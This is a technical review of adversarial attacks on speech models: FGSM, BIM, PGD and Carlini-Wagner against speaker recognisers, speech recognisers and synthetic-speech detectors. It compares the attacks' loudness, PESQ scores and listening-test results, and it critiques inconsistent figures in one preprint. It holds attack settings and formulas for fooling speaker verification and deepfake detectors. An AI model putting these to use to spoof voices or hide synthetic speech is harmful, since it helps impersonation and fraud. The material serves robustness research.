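Between 2020 and 2022, several groups attacked speech models with both FGSM and an iterative method at the same limit. The models are now old, but the tests compare the attacks directly. This section uses each paper's names for the attacks, so some attacks called PGD are BIM by this report's definitions.

### 251 speakers at a limit of 0.002

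Jati and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. They trained it on 90% of each speaker's recordings and attacked the rest. Without an attack, the network named the right speaker 94% of the time. FGSM at a limit of 0.002 cut this to 25%, still far above the 0.4% expected from random guessing. PGD with 100 steps of 0.0004 cut it to 0%.

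The SNR was about 30 dB for both attacks, as expected from equal limits, so PGD outperformed the other attack with roughly the same amount of noise.

PGD's lead over FGSM shrinks when the attack is computed on one network and used against another. Its many small steps fit the perturbation closely to the first network, and much of that extra fit doesn't carry over to the second. Jati and colleagues computed attacks on the smaller network and tested them on a larger one with a different design, which identified the speaker in 87% of clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 40% under FGSM and 36% under PGD. Attacks computed on the larger network reduced the smaller one's accuracy to 16% under FGSM and 8% under PGD.

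### PESQ

Jati and colleagues used PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), an algorithm standardised for testing telephone connections, to estimate how the attacked speech sounds. PESQ needs both the original and the altered recording. It converts each into a loudness spectrum, an estimate of how loud the sound seems to a listener at each frequency over time, and turns the differences into a score from −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better. Some papers describe the scale as running from 1 to 5, like the human listener ratings PESQ is designed to predict.

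PESQ predicts how people would rate the quality of speech, not whether they could tell it from the original. Listeners can hear a faint hiss and still rate a recording highly. Jati and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can be more accurate, but they chose PESQ because listening tests take time and money.

At a limit of 0.0005, the average PESQ score was above 4 for both FGSM and PGD. PGD still reduced accuracy to 0% at an SNR of about 40 dB. PESQ scores fell steadily as the limit rose. At 0.2, far beyond the range of the main experiments, the SNR was below −10 dB and PESQ below 1.5.

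### The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the change as small as it can

FGSM, BIM and PGD raise the loss as much as they can within a limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. It minimises

size of δ + c · max(Z_true − Z_other + κ, 0)

where δ is the perturbation, Z_true is the model's score for the true speaker, and Z_other is its highest score for anyone else. The second term is zero once the wrong speaker leads by at least κ (kappa), a margin that the attacker chooses. From then on, the attack can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. The constant c balances the two terms. The attacker searches for a good value by raising c when an attempt fails and lowering it when one succeeds.

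Jati and colleagues tried two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The first measures a perturbation by its largest change to any sample. At the same limit of 0.002 as FGSM and PGD, it reduced accuracy to 2%, with an SNR about 30 dB higher than theirs. The second uses the L2 norm and reduced accuracy to 0%, with an SNR of around 75 dB and a PESQ of about 4.4, close to the top of the scale. One sentence in the paper describes the first version as more perceptible than PGD and FGSM, but this must be a mistake, since its PESQ scores are better and the paper concludes that Carlini-Wagner gave the best quality.

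For speech with an RMS of 0.05, a perturbation at an SNR of 75 dB has an RMS of less than a third of a 16-bit step. If the original came from a 16-bit file, saving the attacked audio in the same format would erase the change to most samples.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* avoids this problem by saving every attacked recording in 16 bits before testing it. The experiment used 1,000 recordings of ten speakers and an older type of recogniser that was 99.8% accurate on clean speech. FGSM and PGD both had a limit of 0.002, and each PGD step was a fifth of that.

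| Attack | Accuracy | Average loss | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3% | 3.9 | 28.5 dB | 2.23 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 45.9 | 32.8 dB | 2.85 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% | 54.5 | 31.6 dB | 2.72 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 67.1 | 31.3 dB | 2.70 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), margin 0 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 53.0 dB | 4.24 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), margin 20 | 0% | 21.7 | 42.1 dB | 3.60 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), margin 50 | 0% | 51.9 | 30.4 dB | 2.46 |

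With no margin, the change Carlini-Wagner makes to the audio is more than 20 dB quieter than PGD's, mostly because Carlini-Wagner stops as soon as the model is barely wrong, while PGD keeps going. With a margin of 50, Carlini-Wagner reaches about the same loss as 20 steps of PGD, and its change is about the same size.

The Carlini-Wagner attack with no margin stops early, which makes it fragile. When the researchers replaced each sample with the average of its neighbours before recognition, accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner recordings recovered from 6.5% to 96.8%, while accuracy on the PGD recordings stayed at 0%.

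Carlini-Wagner can also be slow. Hossen and Hei (2022) report in *aaeCAPTCHA* that an early version, which makes a speech recogniser produce a chosen phrase, took about an hour per recording on one graphics card. Their own PGD attack, which only has to cause errors, processed 500 recordings in under four minutes on a server with four newer cards.

### Why extra steps soon stop helping

In the table above, 10 PGD steps reduce accuracy to zero. Another 90 steps raise the average loss by almost half, so the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The SNR falls by only 1.5 dB because most samples are already at or near the limit.

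Jati and colleagues measured the effect of extra steps on a network that kept some of its accuracy under attack. They had trained it on PGD attacks to make it more resistant. At a limit of 0.002, its accuracy was about 48% after ten steps, 45% after 20 and 43% after 100.

They suggest that 20 to 30 steps may be enough to push the samples to the edge of the allowed range, but this is probably only part of the reason. A sample that always moves in the same direction needs only five steps to reach the edge, so the later gains more likely come from samples that must reverse direction when their gradient changes sign. Few samples are still reversing usefully after 20 steps.

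Random restarts are another way to use computing time. Joshi and colleagues compared BIM with PGD from ten random starts on a defended speaker classifier. The defence added Gaussian noise to each recording and then rebuilt the audio with a neural network.

| Attack | Accuracy at a limit of 0.001 | Accuracy at a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, 50 steps | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 75.0% | 70.7% |
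| BIM, 100 steps | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts | 70.1% | 70.5% |

At 50 steps, the restarts made no difference. At 100 steps, they lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, but BIM was a weaker attack with 100 steps than with 50. A longer run from the same start shouldn't be weaker, so the random noise in the defence probably accounts for some of these differences. Without a defence, restarts could lower accuracy only slightly further. Rebuilding the audio without added noise raised accuracy by more than 97 points on average across the BIM and PGD attacks, so the undefended classifier's accuracy must have averaged below 3%.

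### Why FGSM can weaken as its limit grows

A higher limit should help an attacker and could never weaken an ideal attack, because every change allowed at 0.001 is also allowed at 0.002. FGSM can get weaker as the limit rises because it always moves the full distance allowed. Jati and colleagues were surprised to find that their network's accuracy under FGSM first rose with the limit and then levelled off.

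The four-sample example shows how this can happen. Under FGSM, the loss rises by 0.8 for each 0.001 of change until sample 4 passes its peak at 0.0015. After that it rises by only 0.2, because changing sample 4 further lowers the loss. If any one of the other three samples had behaved like sample 4, the total loss would have started to fall at that point, and a limit of 0.0015 would have given a higher loss than 0.003. A real recording has tens of thousands of samples, and more of them pass their peaks as the limit grows.

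Joshi and colleagues tested a much wider range of limits. Their classifiers had to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers was talking in each of 1,283 test recordings. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ThinResNet34, before and after the team retrained its last layers on speech with added Gaussian noise. The second column gives FGSM's SNR on the invented recording with an RMS of 0.05, as a guide to how loud the attacks are.

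| Limit | FGSM's SNR | FGSM | FGSM, noise-trained | BIM | BIM, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54 dB | 98.0% | 96.9% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| 0.001 | 34 dB | 91.1% | 90.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 14 dB | 89.2% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | −6 dB | 85.6% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | −12 dB | 74.5% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original network and the noise-trained version both identified every clean recording correctly. At a limit of 0.1, an FGSM perturbation would be twice as strong as the invented speech, yet the original network still recognised 86% of speakers. The noise-trained version did better at 0.1 than at 0.001. The signs that FGSM computes at the original recording may be little better than random so far away from it. If so, the perturbation acts mostly as noise, which these networks had learned to cope with. BIM was almost completely successful at a limit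 of 0.001.

FGSM's success also varies greatly between models. Of the five single networks that Joshi and colleagues attacked, the weakest against FGSM was a transformer, whose accuracy fell to 76.4% at a limit of 0.01 and 32.1% at 0.2. Jati and colleagues had reduced their network's accuracy to 25% at a limit of 0.002. Joshi and colleagues' networks had first been trained to recognise more than 6,000 speakers from recordings mixed with noise and echoes, which may explain part of the difference. BIM reduced every single network to 0.2% accuracy or less at 0.01, so a model that withstands FGSM may have almost no resistance to an attack with a few more steps.

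Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, gave a similar ranking. The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. It was 2.2% on clean speech, and guessing would give 50%. At a limit of 0.0001, FGSM raised it to 18.7% and BIM to 48.9%. At limits of both 0.001 and 0.01, FGSM gave about 38%, while BIM reached 50%.

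### FoolHD: a quality gap smaller than the spread

*FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) compared FGSM with ten steps of BIM at a limit of 0.004. It used 2,500 four-second clips from 250 speakers in VoxCeleb, a collection of real-world speech with many accents. Its recogniser correctly identified the speaker in 98.3% of the clean clips.

The second quality measure, alongside PESQ, is a learned just-noticeable-difference score. It uses a neural network trained on pairs of clips that people had judged for similarity. The score is the distance between the network's internal representations of the original and attacked clips. Identical clips score 0, and speech compared with random noise scores about 5, so lower is better.

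| | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| PESQ, mean ± standard deviation | 3.21 ± 0.63 | 3.36 ± 0.61 |
| Just-noticeable-difference score, mean ± standard deviation | 1.29 ± 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.88 |

BIM scores better than FGSM on both quality measures, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 2,500 clips, gaps this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small in practice. If PESQ scores follow a normal distribution, a random BIM clip would outscore a random FGSM clip made from another recording only about 57% of the time. The choice of recording affects quality much more than the choice between these two attacks.

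Differences in loudness between the recordings probably cause much of the spread, since the same limit gives a quiet clip a lower SNR. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that a limit on each sample isn't enough to make the attacked audio sound like the original. Their attack, which has no such limit, trains a network to hide the change in each recording. This attack reduced accuracy to 1.2% with a PESQ of 4.37 ± 0.08, one point higher than BIM's and with hardly any spread.

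The size of the improvement depends on which of the two quality measures is used. The new attack's just-noticeable-difference score was 0.97 ± 0.77, barely better than BIM's 1.05.

### Audio CAPTCHAs: limits from 250 to 400

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. The audio version plays a short phrase for the user to type, but speech recognisers can now do this too. Hossen and Hei proposed using adversarial attacks to alter the recordings so that speech recognisers fail but people still understand the words. The change doesn't need to be inaudible, and their limits on its size are roughly four to six times the 0.002 that Jati and colleagues used in their main tests.

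The attacks targeted DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, using 500 LibriSpeech clips of 6 to 12 words. Their success was measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds extra words. On clean audio it was 6.6%.

Each PGD figure below is the mean over 81 combinations of step size and number of steps at a given limit. The limits and mean absolute perturbations are in 16-bit units, with the value on the scale from −1 to 1 in brackets.

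| Limit | FGSM: word error rate | PGD: word error rate | FGSM: SNR | PGD: SNR | PGD: mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.0076) | 55.7% | 111.8% | 17.0 dB | 17.5 dB | 227 (0.0069) |
| 300 (0.0092) | 59.8% | 112.3% | 15.4 dB | 16.2 dB | 264 (0.0080) |
| 350 (0.0107) | 63.5% | 112.5% | 14.0 dB | 15.0 dB | 297 (0.0091) |
| 400 (0.0122) | 67.6% | 112.2% | 12.9 dB | 14.1 dB | 328 (0.0100) |

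The paper describes the L1 norms in the last column as sums of absolute changes, but they must be averages per sample. A total of 227 over even one second of audio would average 0.014 units per sample, far too little for an SNR of 17.5 dB. As averages, the figures agree with the SNRs. At the lowest limit, FGSM changes nearly every sample by 250 units, and PGD's changes are 0.6 dB quieter, so their RMS is about 234. PGD's average of 227, with no change above 250, allows an RMS between 227 and 238.

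PGD's average change falls from 91% of the limit when the limit is 250 to 82% when it is 400. Hossen and Hei used the same range of step sizes and step counts throughout, so samples had to change more to reach a higher limit but had the same steps in which to do it.

At nearly equal loudness, PGD causes almost twice as many word errors as FGSM (SNR of 15.0 dB for PGD at a limit of 350, and 15.4 dB for FGSM at 300). PGD at the lowest limit is even more effective than FGSM at the highest, with nearly 5 dB less noise, so a small difference in loudness can't explain PGD's greater strength.

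Hossen and Hei recruited 100 online workers to test whether people could still solve the CAPTCHAs after an attack. Each worker transcribed 12 clips, some clean and some attacked, and a solution counted only if every word was right. Participants solved 85% of the clean clips, compared with 77% of PGD clips at a limit of 250, 73% at 300, 74% at 350 and 70% at 400. The test didn't include FGSM clips, so it doesn't show whether they are easier or harder to understand than PGD clips. Hossen and Hei also didn't ask participants whether they heard any noise.

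### Better sound or just less noise?

The iterative attacks had higher SNR and better PESQ scores than the single-step attacks wherever these studies report exact figures for both. The simplest explanation is that their changes are quieter. In the ten-speaker results, PESQ and SNR rank FGSM, the three PGD runs and the three Carlini-Wagner settings in the same order. Nothing in those figures suggests that PGD's pattern of changes sounds better than FGSM's at the same strength.

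In a newer comparison, *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, Park and Kim (2026) gave FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD the same limit and got similar results. The iterative attacks took 20 steps, each a twentieth of the limit. On ResNet34-V, one of the three models, the three attacks scored as follows.

| Attack | SNR | PESQ | Equal error rate |
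|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.6 dB | 2.61 | 41.7% |
| PGD | 29.9 dB | 2.84 | 40.1% |
| Iterative FGSM | 33.9 dB | 3.29 | 42.3% |
| Park and Kim's masked FGSM | 33.9 dB | 3.68 | 42.6% |

PESQ again follows SNR for the three standard attacks. PGD's perturbation is 4 dB louder than iterative FGSM's, and one would expect a random start to make it louder. The masked attack confines the change to the times and frequencies where the speech is strong, and it scores 0.39 higher than iterative FGSM at the same SNR. PESQ scores can therefore rise when a perturbation is better placed, which makes the lack of such a gain for the ordinary iterative attacks over FGSM more informative.

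Unlike in the older studies, the error rates are close together on all three models, and no standard attack is consistently the strongest. But these attacks may not have changed the audio samples directly. Park and Kim give the limit as 0.0002, a tenth of the limit Jati and colleagues used on the same dataset. With that limit, FGSM should have an SNR of about 50 dB on samples scaled from −1 to 1, but theirs is below 28 dB. Their masked attack changes the power spectrum and then converts it back to audio. If the standard attacks did the same, the limit applied to the energy at each frequency, and the similar error rates don't contradict the results on raw audio.

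## A 2026 synthetic-speech test in which the attacks differed in loudness

In the equal-limit experiments above, FGSM's perturbation was at most about 4 dB louder than PGD's. The June preprint *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026) reports a gap of 30 dB, which means FGSM's perturbation had about 32 times the amplitude of PGD's. The researchers conclude that PGD preserves audio quality better than FGSM or BIM. But BIM and PGD are nearly the same method, and the settings listed in the preprint can't produce gaps this large.

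### One perturbation for every clip

The experiment tests detectors of synthetic speech. Many speech generators end with a vocoder, a network that turns a spectrogram into a waveform and may leave traces that a detector can learn. The researchers used four vocoders and speech derived from a standard corpus. *The LJ Speech Dataset* (Ito and Johnson, 2017) describes the corpus as 13,100 short clips of one person reading non-fiction, taken from LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project. The files are 16-bit, at 22,050 samples per second.

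The researchers computed every attack on AASIST, a detector that takes the waveform as input and labels it real or fake. They wanted AASIST to label synthetic speech as real, so FGSM, BIM and PGD moved samples in the direction that lowers the loss for "real". The formulas are otherwise standard.

Each attack produced a single universal perturbation, four seconds (88,200 samples) long, which the researchers added to speech from all four vocoders. BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each ran for 5,000 steps. BIM and PGD used a step size of 0.0003, and PGD started from a random point within the limit. The table of settings gives the waveform limit as "0.003 / 0.006" without assigning either number to an attack.

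| Attack on the waveform | Average SNR | Word error rate | Synthetic clips that AASIST labelled real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.33 dB | 17.53% | 0% |
| BIM | 6.59 dB | 12.84% | 100% |
| PGD | 33.33 dB | 4.03% | 34.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 24.28 dB | 4.07% | 83.58% |

The word error rates come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which had an error rate of 3.96% on the synthetic speech before any attack. The researchers suspect that FGSM and BIM succeed against some detectors partly because they simply damage the signal. They consider PGD and Carlini-Wagner the better attacks because these fool detectors while leaving the speech intelligible.

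The suspicion about damage is reasonable, because at an SNR of 3.33 dB the perturbation is about two thirds as strong as the speech. The credit to PGD is harder to accept, because the table doesn't compare the methods at equal loudness. Among BIM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, AASIST was wrong more often when the perturbation was louder. PGD's lower success and cleaner sound could both come from its much smaller perturbation, and BIM might have done just as well with one of the same size.

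### Whisper's errors fit the reported noise

One way to explain the low SNRs would be a mistake in calculating them, but the word error rates suggest that the noise was really there. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a study of how to make Whisper faster, includes a test with ordinary white noise added to 200 clips of read speech. Its results for two sizes of Whisper, without the speed-up, were:

| SNR | Whisper-Small: word error rate | Whisper-Large-v3: word error rate |
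|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 4.72% | 4.21% |
| 20 dB | 4.84% | 4.38% |
| 10 dB | 7.87% | 5.04% |
| 5 dB | 12.65% | 7.32% |
| 0 dB | 27.73% | 15.34% |

A straight line between the 0 and 5 dB results for Whisper-Small gives about 17.7% at FGSM's SNR of 3.33 dB, compared with 17.53% in the preprint. The same method gives about 11% at BIM's SNR, compared with 12.84%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the speech was different and the perturbations weren't white noise. Still, errors of this size are to be expected if the FGSM and BIM recordings were as noisy as reported.

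A low word error rate is also weak evidence that a change is inaudible, as the white-noise results show. At 20 dB the noise has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, which listeners would usually notice in the pauses, yet it raised Whisper-Small's error rate by only 0.12 percentage points. Whisper could still transcribe the words after PGD, with an error rate of 4.03%, but people may or may not have heard the change.

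### Checking the SNRs against the limits

PGD's random start lets us check the SNRs without the recordings. At a limit of 0.003, the start alone has an RMS of 0.0017. An SNR of 33.33 dB means that the speech's RMS is 46 times the perturbation's. If the finished perturbation is no weaker than the random start, the speech must have an RMS of at least 0.080.

The RMS of an FGSM perturbation can't exceed the attack's limit, so even at the larger limit of 0.006, the SNR on this speech would be at least 22.5 dB. The reported 3.33 dB would require a perturbation with an RMS of 0.055, about nine times that limit. The next table gives the same calculation for all four attacks, taking the speech's RMS as exactly 0.080. Louder speech would raise every figure in the second and third columns in proportion.

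| Attack | RMS of the perturbation implied by its SNR | Compared with a limit of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0017 | 0.3 times |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0049 | 0.8 times |
| BIM | 0.038 | 6 times |
| FGSM | 0.055 | 9 times |

The most favourable reading of the preprint is that PGD had the smaller limit and FGSM the larger one. If both attacks had the same limit, whether 0.003 or 0.006, FGSM's SNR should be at least 28.5 dB.

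The calculation assumes that PGD's steps didn't shrink its random start. To shrink it, they would have had to move most of the 88,200 samples back towards zero, and PGD's loss doesn't reward small changes. Random steps wouldn't have shrunk it either. A sample can cross the whole range from −0.003 to 0.003 in 20 steps of 0.0003, so 5,000 random steps up or down, with clipping, would have left the changes spread about evenly over the range, with an RMS of 0.0018.

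The SNRs for individual vocoders show how much larger FGSM's changes were than PGD's, without any assumption about the speech level. FGSM's SNR was 2.95 dB on speech from the vocoder HiFi-GAN and 4.09 dB on StyleMelGAN, while PGD's was 32.90 and 34.10 dB. The gap between the attacks was between 29.9 and 30.1 dB on all four vocoders, as expected if each attack's perturbation stayed the same size while the speech level varied slightly. If FGSM had stayed within 0.006, this gap would put PGD's RMS below 0.0002, about a ninth of the RMS of its random start at the smaller limit. At least one of the two attacks therefore doesn't match its listed settings.

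The usual volume of audiobooks suggests that the FGSM figures are the inconsistent ones. Ruth, a long-standing LibriVox volunteer, wrote on the project's forum that its recommended volume roughly matches the requirements of ACX, Audible's production service. ACX asks for an RMS between 23 and 18 dB below full scale, which is 0.071 to 0.126 on the scale from −1 to 1. The 0.080 inferred from PGD falls inside that range. An SNR of 3.33 dB for FGSM at a limit of 0.006 would require speech with an RMS of about 0.009, or 41 dB below full scale. The vocoders may have changed the volume somewhat, but lowering it to 18 dB below the bottom of the range would be a drastic change.

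### What could have caused the gap

The preprint describes BIM and PGD as following the same update rule, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises against counting them as two different attacks. At equal limits, BIM's RMS could exceed that of PGD's random start by at most 4.8 dB. With limits of 0.006 for BIM and 0.003 for PGD, it could do so by at most 10.8 dB. The reported gap is 26.7 dB, so it probably reflects different settings, scaling or code.

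A higher limit for both FGSM and BIM would explain most of the figures. BIM's perturbation has 69% of FGSM's RMS, which is plausible for two attacks with the same limit, since BIM doesn't change every sample by the full limit. If someone typed 0.06 instead of 0.006 for these two attacks and ran PGD at 0.003, the speech would have an RMS of 0.088 and PGD's perturbation an RMS of 0.0019, both believable. This is a guess, and checking the code could prove it wrong.

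A lack of clipping is a weaker explanation. It could let BIM's changes grow far beyond the limit over 5,000 steps, but it can't explain FGSM's result, because FGSM takes a single step no larger than the limit.

A change of volume before saving could also produce a low SNR. Making a recording 68% louder, with no other change, gives an SNR of about 3.3 dB. But that SNR would be the same for loud and quiet speech, whereas the SNRs of FGSM and the other three attacks were all about 1 dB higher on StyleMelGAN. A moderate change of volume is also unlikely to quadruple Whisper's error rate.

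The researchers ran the same four attacks on the strengths of the frequencies in a short-time Fourier transform, then converted the result back to audio. PGD went from the quietest of the four to by far the loudest, with an SNR of 11.20 dB, against 42.07 dB for FGSM, 46.68 dB for BIM and 49.77 dB for Carlini-Wagner. The other three kept their order. The researchers describe this as a harsher trade-off between distortion and effectiveness for PGD in the frequency domain. But BIM and PGD share an update rule there too, and PGD's random start is a poor explanation for a perturbation 35 dB louder than BIM's. If PGD were inherently gentler than BIM, one would expect it to be quieter on spectra as well as on waveforms.

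*BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors* (2025), an earlier study of similar detectors, notes that FGSM and BIM can both keep a high SNR, which gives no reason to expect loud waveform attacks from either. This agrees with the equal-limit results on speaker recognition, where FGSM at 0.002 had an SNR of roughly 30 dB.

FGSM's success rate is also odd. AASIST's accuracy before the attack averaged 94.5% across the vocoders, so it presumably classified about one synthetic clip in 18 as real, but after FGSM it classified none as real. When an attack improves a model's accuracy, the code can be faulty. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined a defence called Sabre whose published accuracy on spoken commands was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. On two image datasets, changing one line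 of the evaluation code reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%.

FGSM's 0% success rate also has a more innocent possible explanation. The original gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of a perturbation this large, and loud noise may make AASIST more likely to classify speech as synthetic. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### What a paper needs to report

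Four pieces of information for each attack would have let readers settle most of these questions:

- **The limit**, on a stated scale. "0.003 / 0.006" could mean two experiments, or different limits for different attacks.
- **The RMS the perturbation actually reached**, measured on the finished audio, ideally with the largest change to any sample. A maximum of 0.055 beside a limit of 0.006 would have exposed the problem at once.
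- **The RMS of the original speech**, over the same stretch of audio as the perturbation's. Clips in LJ Speech average 6.57 seconds, but the perturbation lasts four. Leaving the rest of an average clip unchanged would raise its SNR by about 2 dB compared with repeating the perturbation to the end.
- **Any scaling or clipping before saving.** If the software adjusts each file's volume, the researchers should compare the two versions before that step or apply the same factor to both.

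For audio whose volume has already changed, *SoundBreak* (2026) uses a scale-invariant SNR. This measure scales the original to match the attacked recording as closely as possible and counts only the remaining difference as noise. A recording that is 68% louder but otherwise identical therefore has no noise by this measure. Reporting the scale-invariant SNR beside the ordinary SNR would show how much of a low ordinary SNR comes from the change in volume.

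Several other papers from 2026 set the attacks' loudness directly. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, held every method to an SNR of at least 20 dB and included white noise of matching length and strength, to separate an attack's effect from that of noise in general. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends a random-noise control, along with publishing the code and every setting.

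*TransferBreaker* (2026) compares attacks on speech recognisers under a shared budget of 27 dB, which it describes as equal perturbation energy. But it enforces the budget with a cap on each sample, which doesn't guarantee equal energy, so readers still need the SNR that each attack reached.

The same applies to budgets on total energy. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* distinguishes between rescaling a perturbation to match a target SNR exactly and shrinking it only when it is too strong. The second rule leaves weak perturbations unchanged, so two sounds with the same nominal SNR can differ in loudness.

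## Listening tests: what people hear depends on the recording and the question

Giving every attack the same loudness makes a comparison fair, but finding out whether people hear the attacks requires a listening test. Most published listening tests used attacks other than FGSM, BIM and PGD, so they can't rank these three, but they can test the rules of thumb that researchers rely on, such as the −32 dB threshold for peaks.

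### Quiet, medium and loud recordings

Vadillo and Santana played spoken commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop" to 18 listeners, with and without their universal DeepFool perturbations. Most of these perturbations met that threshold.

The main experiment was an ABX test, in which the listener hears clips A and B, then clip X, which repeats one of them, and says which one it repeats. A and B were the original and the attacked version, in either order. Someone who hears no difference will guess right about half the time. Each listener did six trials, all with recordings from one of three loudness groups.

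| Recordings | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78% to 98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38% to 72% |

The listeners' confidence matched their scores. They reported high confidence in more than 75% of their answers on quiet and medium recordings and low confidence in 75% of their answers on loud ones.

The result that favours the attacker comes from the loud group, whose clips are unusually loud. Vadillo and Santana sorted the clips by mean absolute amplitude in decibels. If their figures refer to 16-bit units, as seems likely from their range of 30 to 85 dB, the boundaries between the groups are about 0.01 and 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1. The invented recording, with a mean absolute value of 0.035, would count as medium, and so would most audiobooks.

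Before the ABX test, each listener rated the naturalness of 12 single clips from 1 (clearly perturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly free of artificial sounds). Listeners gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of clean clips and 33% of attacked clips. In the quiet group, 86.9% of attacked clips scored 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of clean ones. In the loud group, attacked clips scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean ones did.

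These perturbations were weaker than FGSM's at a limit of 0.002. Vadillo and Santana capped the L2 norm at 0.1, which over 16,000 samples means an RMS of at most 0.0008, so FGSM's change would be at least 8 dB stronger. The two may contain different frequencies, and some frequencies are easier to hear than others. Still, people who notice the weaker change in medium recordings will quite probably notice the stronger one.

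Vadillo and Santana recommend measuring the perturbation separately in the speech and the background. In one of their online sound examples, the perturbation is at −25 dB by the usual measure, which covers the whole clip, and −9 dB in the background alone. In another, the figures are −32 dB and −7 dB. The second perturbation is 7 dB weaker than the first relative to the whole recording, but 2 dB stronger in the background.

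### What a score near 50% can rule out

Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners can't distinguish the loud attacked clips from the originals. Listeners gave 20 correct answers out of 36, but 36 answers are too few to support that conclusion, because the score is consistent both with pure guessing and with listeners often hearing the difference.

Suppose a listener truly hears the difference in a share h of the trials and guesses in the rest. Half the guesses are right, so

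expected accuracy = h + (1 − h)/2 = (1 + h)/2

and h = 2 × accuracy − 1. The loud group's 55.6% gives an h of 11%. But the 95% interval runs up to 72%, which gives 44%. The data therefore can't exclude listeners who heard the perturbation in more than two trials out of five.

Vadillo and Santana report a p-value of 0.31, meaning that people who guess every time would get 20 or more of the 36 answers right in 31% of such experiments. This is not the probability that the attack is inaudible, and it doesn't show that listeners can't hear the attack. A test of 36 trials needs at least 24 correct answers to reach the usual 5% level. Listeners who hear the difference in a quarter of trials and guess in the rest would average 62.5% correct and reach 24 only 37% of the time, so the test would usually miss them.

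The interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats the 36 answers as independent. They came from six people, and two people heard each set of clips. If one listener has unusually good hearing, or one recording makes the noise obvious, that affects several answers at once, and the sample contains less information than 36 independent answers would.

In a larger experiment, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked programs that remove background noise from speech. They called the attack PGD, but it follows the raw gradient and limits the energy at each frequency instead of the change to each sample. Fifteen audio researchers took an ABX test on the same 12 pairs of clips and averaged 59% correct.

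If each person judged each pair once, there were 180 answers. Treating them as independent would give a p-value of about 0.01, strong evidence that people could hear the attack. Schwarzer and colleagues instead used a two-way bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws both the listeners and the clips at random to see how much the average varies. Its lower 95% bound was 47.8%, so the result was compatible with guessing. Scores varied considerably between listeners and between clips, so an average of 59% could mean that everyone occasionally hears the noise or that a few people hear it often.

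### Hearing the words and hearing the noise

In some studies, listeners report which words they heard. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) used an attack that searches for a perturbation with a swarm of candidate solutions and needs no gradients. Its average SNR was 22 dB on spoken commands. They recruited 200 native English speakers online and gave each 20 clean and 20 attacked clips. Listeners picked the right word from a list of ten for 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the attacked ones, and nobody heard the word the attack made the model output.

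But in answer to a second question, about whether they noticed anything abnormal, 38.5% of participants called the attacked clips a little noisy and 10.5% called them noisy. Du and colleagues still consider the attack stealthy, partly because only 7% of participants thought the noise came from the recording itself. The others blamed their equipment or something else, or heard no clear noise. This supports the claim that people wouldn't suspect an attack, which is weaker than the claim that they hear no change. The study gives no figures for how often participants called the clean clips noisy, so it's unclear how much of the reported noise the attack added.

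Vadillo and Santana's listeners named the wrong command for 4 of 106 attacked clips and 9 of 110 clean ones, but the same attack was obvious to them in most ABX trials. People can follow speech through a lot of noise, so correct transcripts are weak evidence that they didn't notice the noise.

Asking whether two clips sound like the same speaker has a similar weakness, because a person's voice stays recognisable through static. Liu and colleagues asked this about synthetic speech altered to fool detectors. Average scores, where 1 means that all raters heard the same person, ranged from 0.967 to 1 for their raw-gradient version of PGD and from 0.858 to 1 for I-FGSM, which is BIM with early stopping. The I-FGSM scores would be among the few published listening results for BIM on raw audio, but all 12 averages and their spreads are identical to those in the table for SimBA, an attack that doesn't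 use gradients. One of the two tables is almost certainly a copying error. Liu and colleagues also don't state how many people rated the clips or how they listened.
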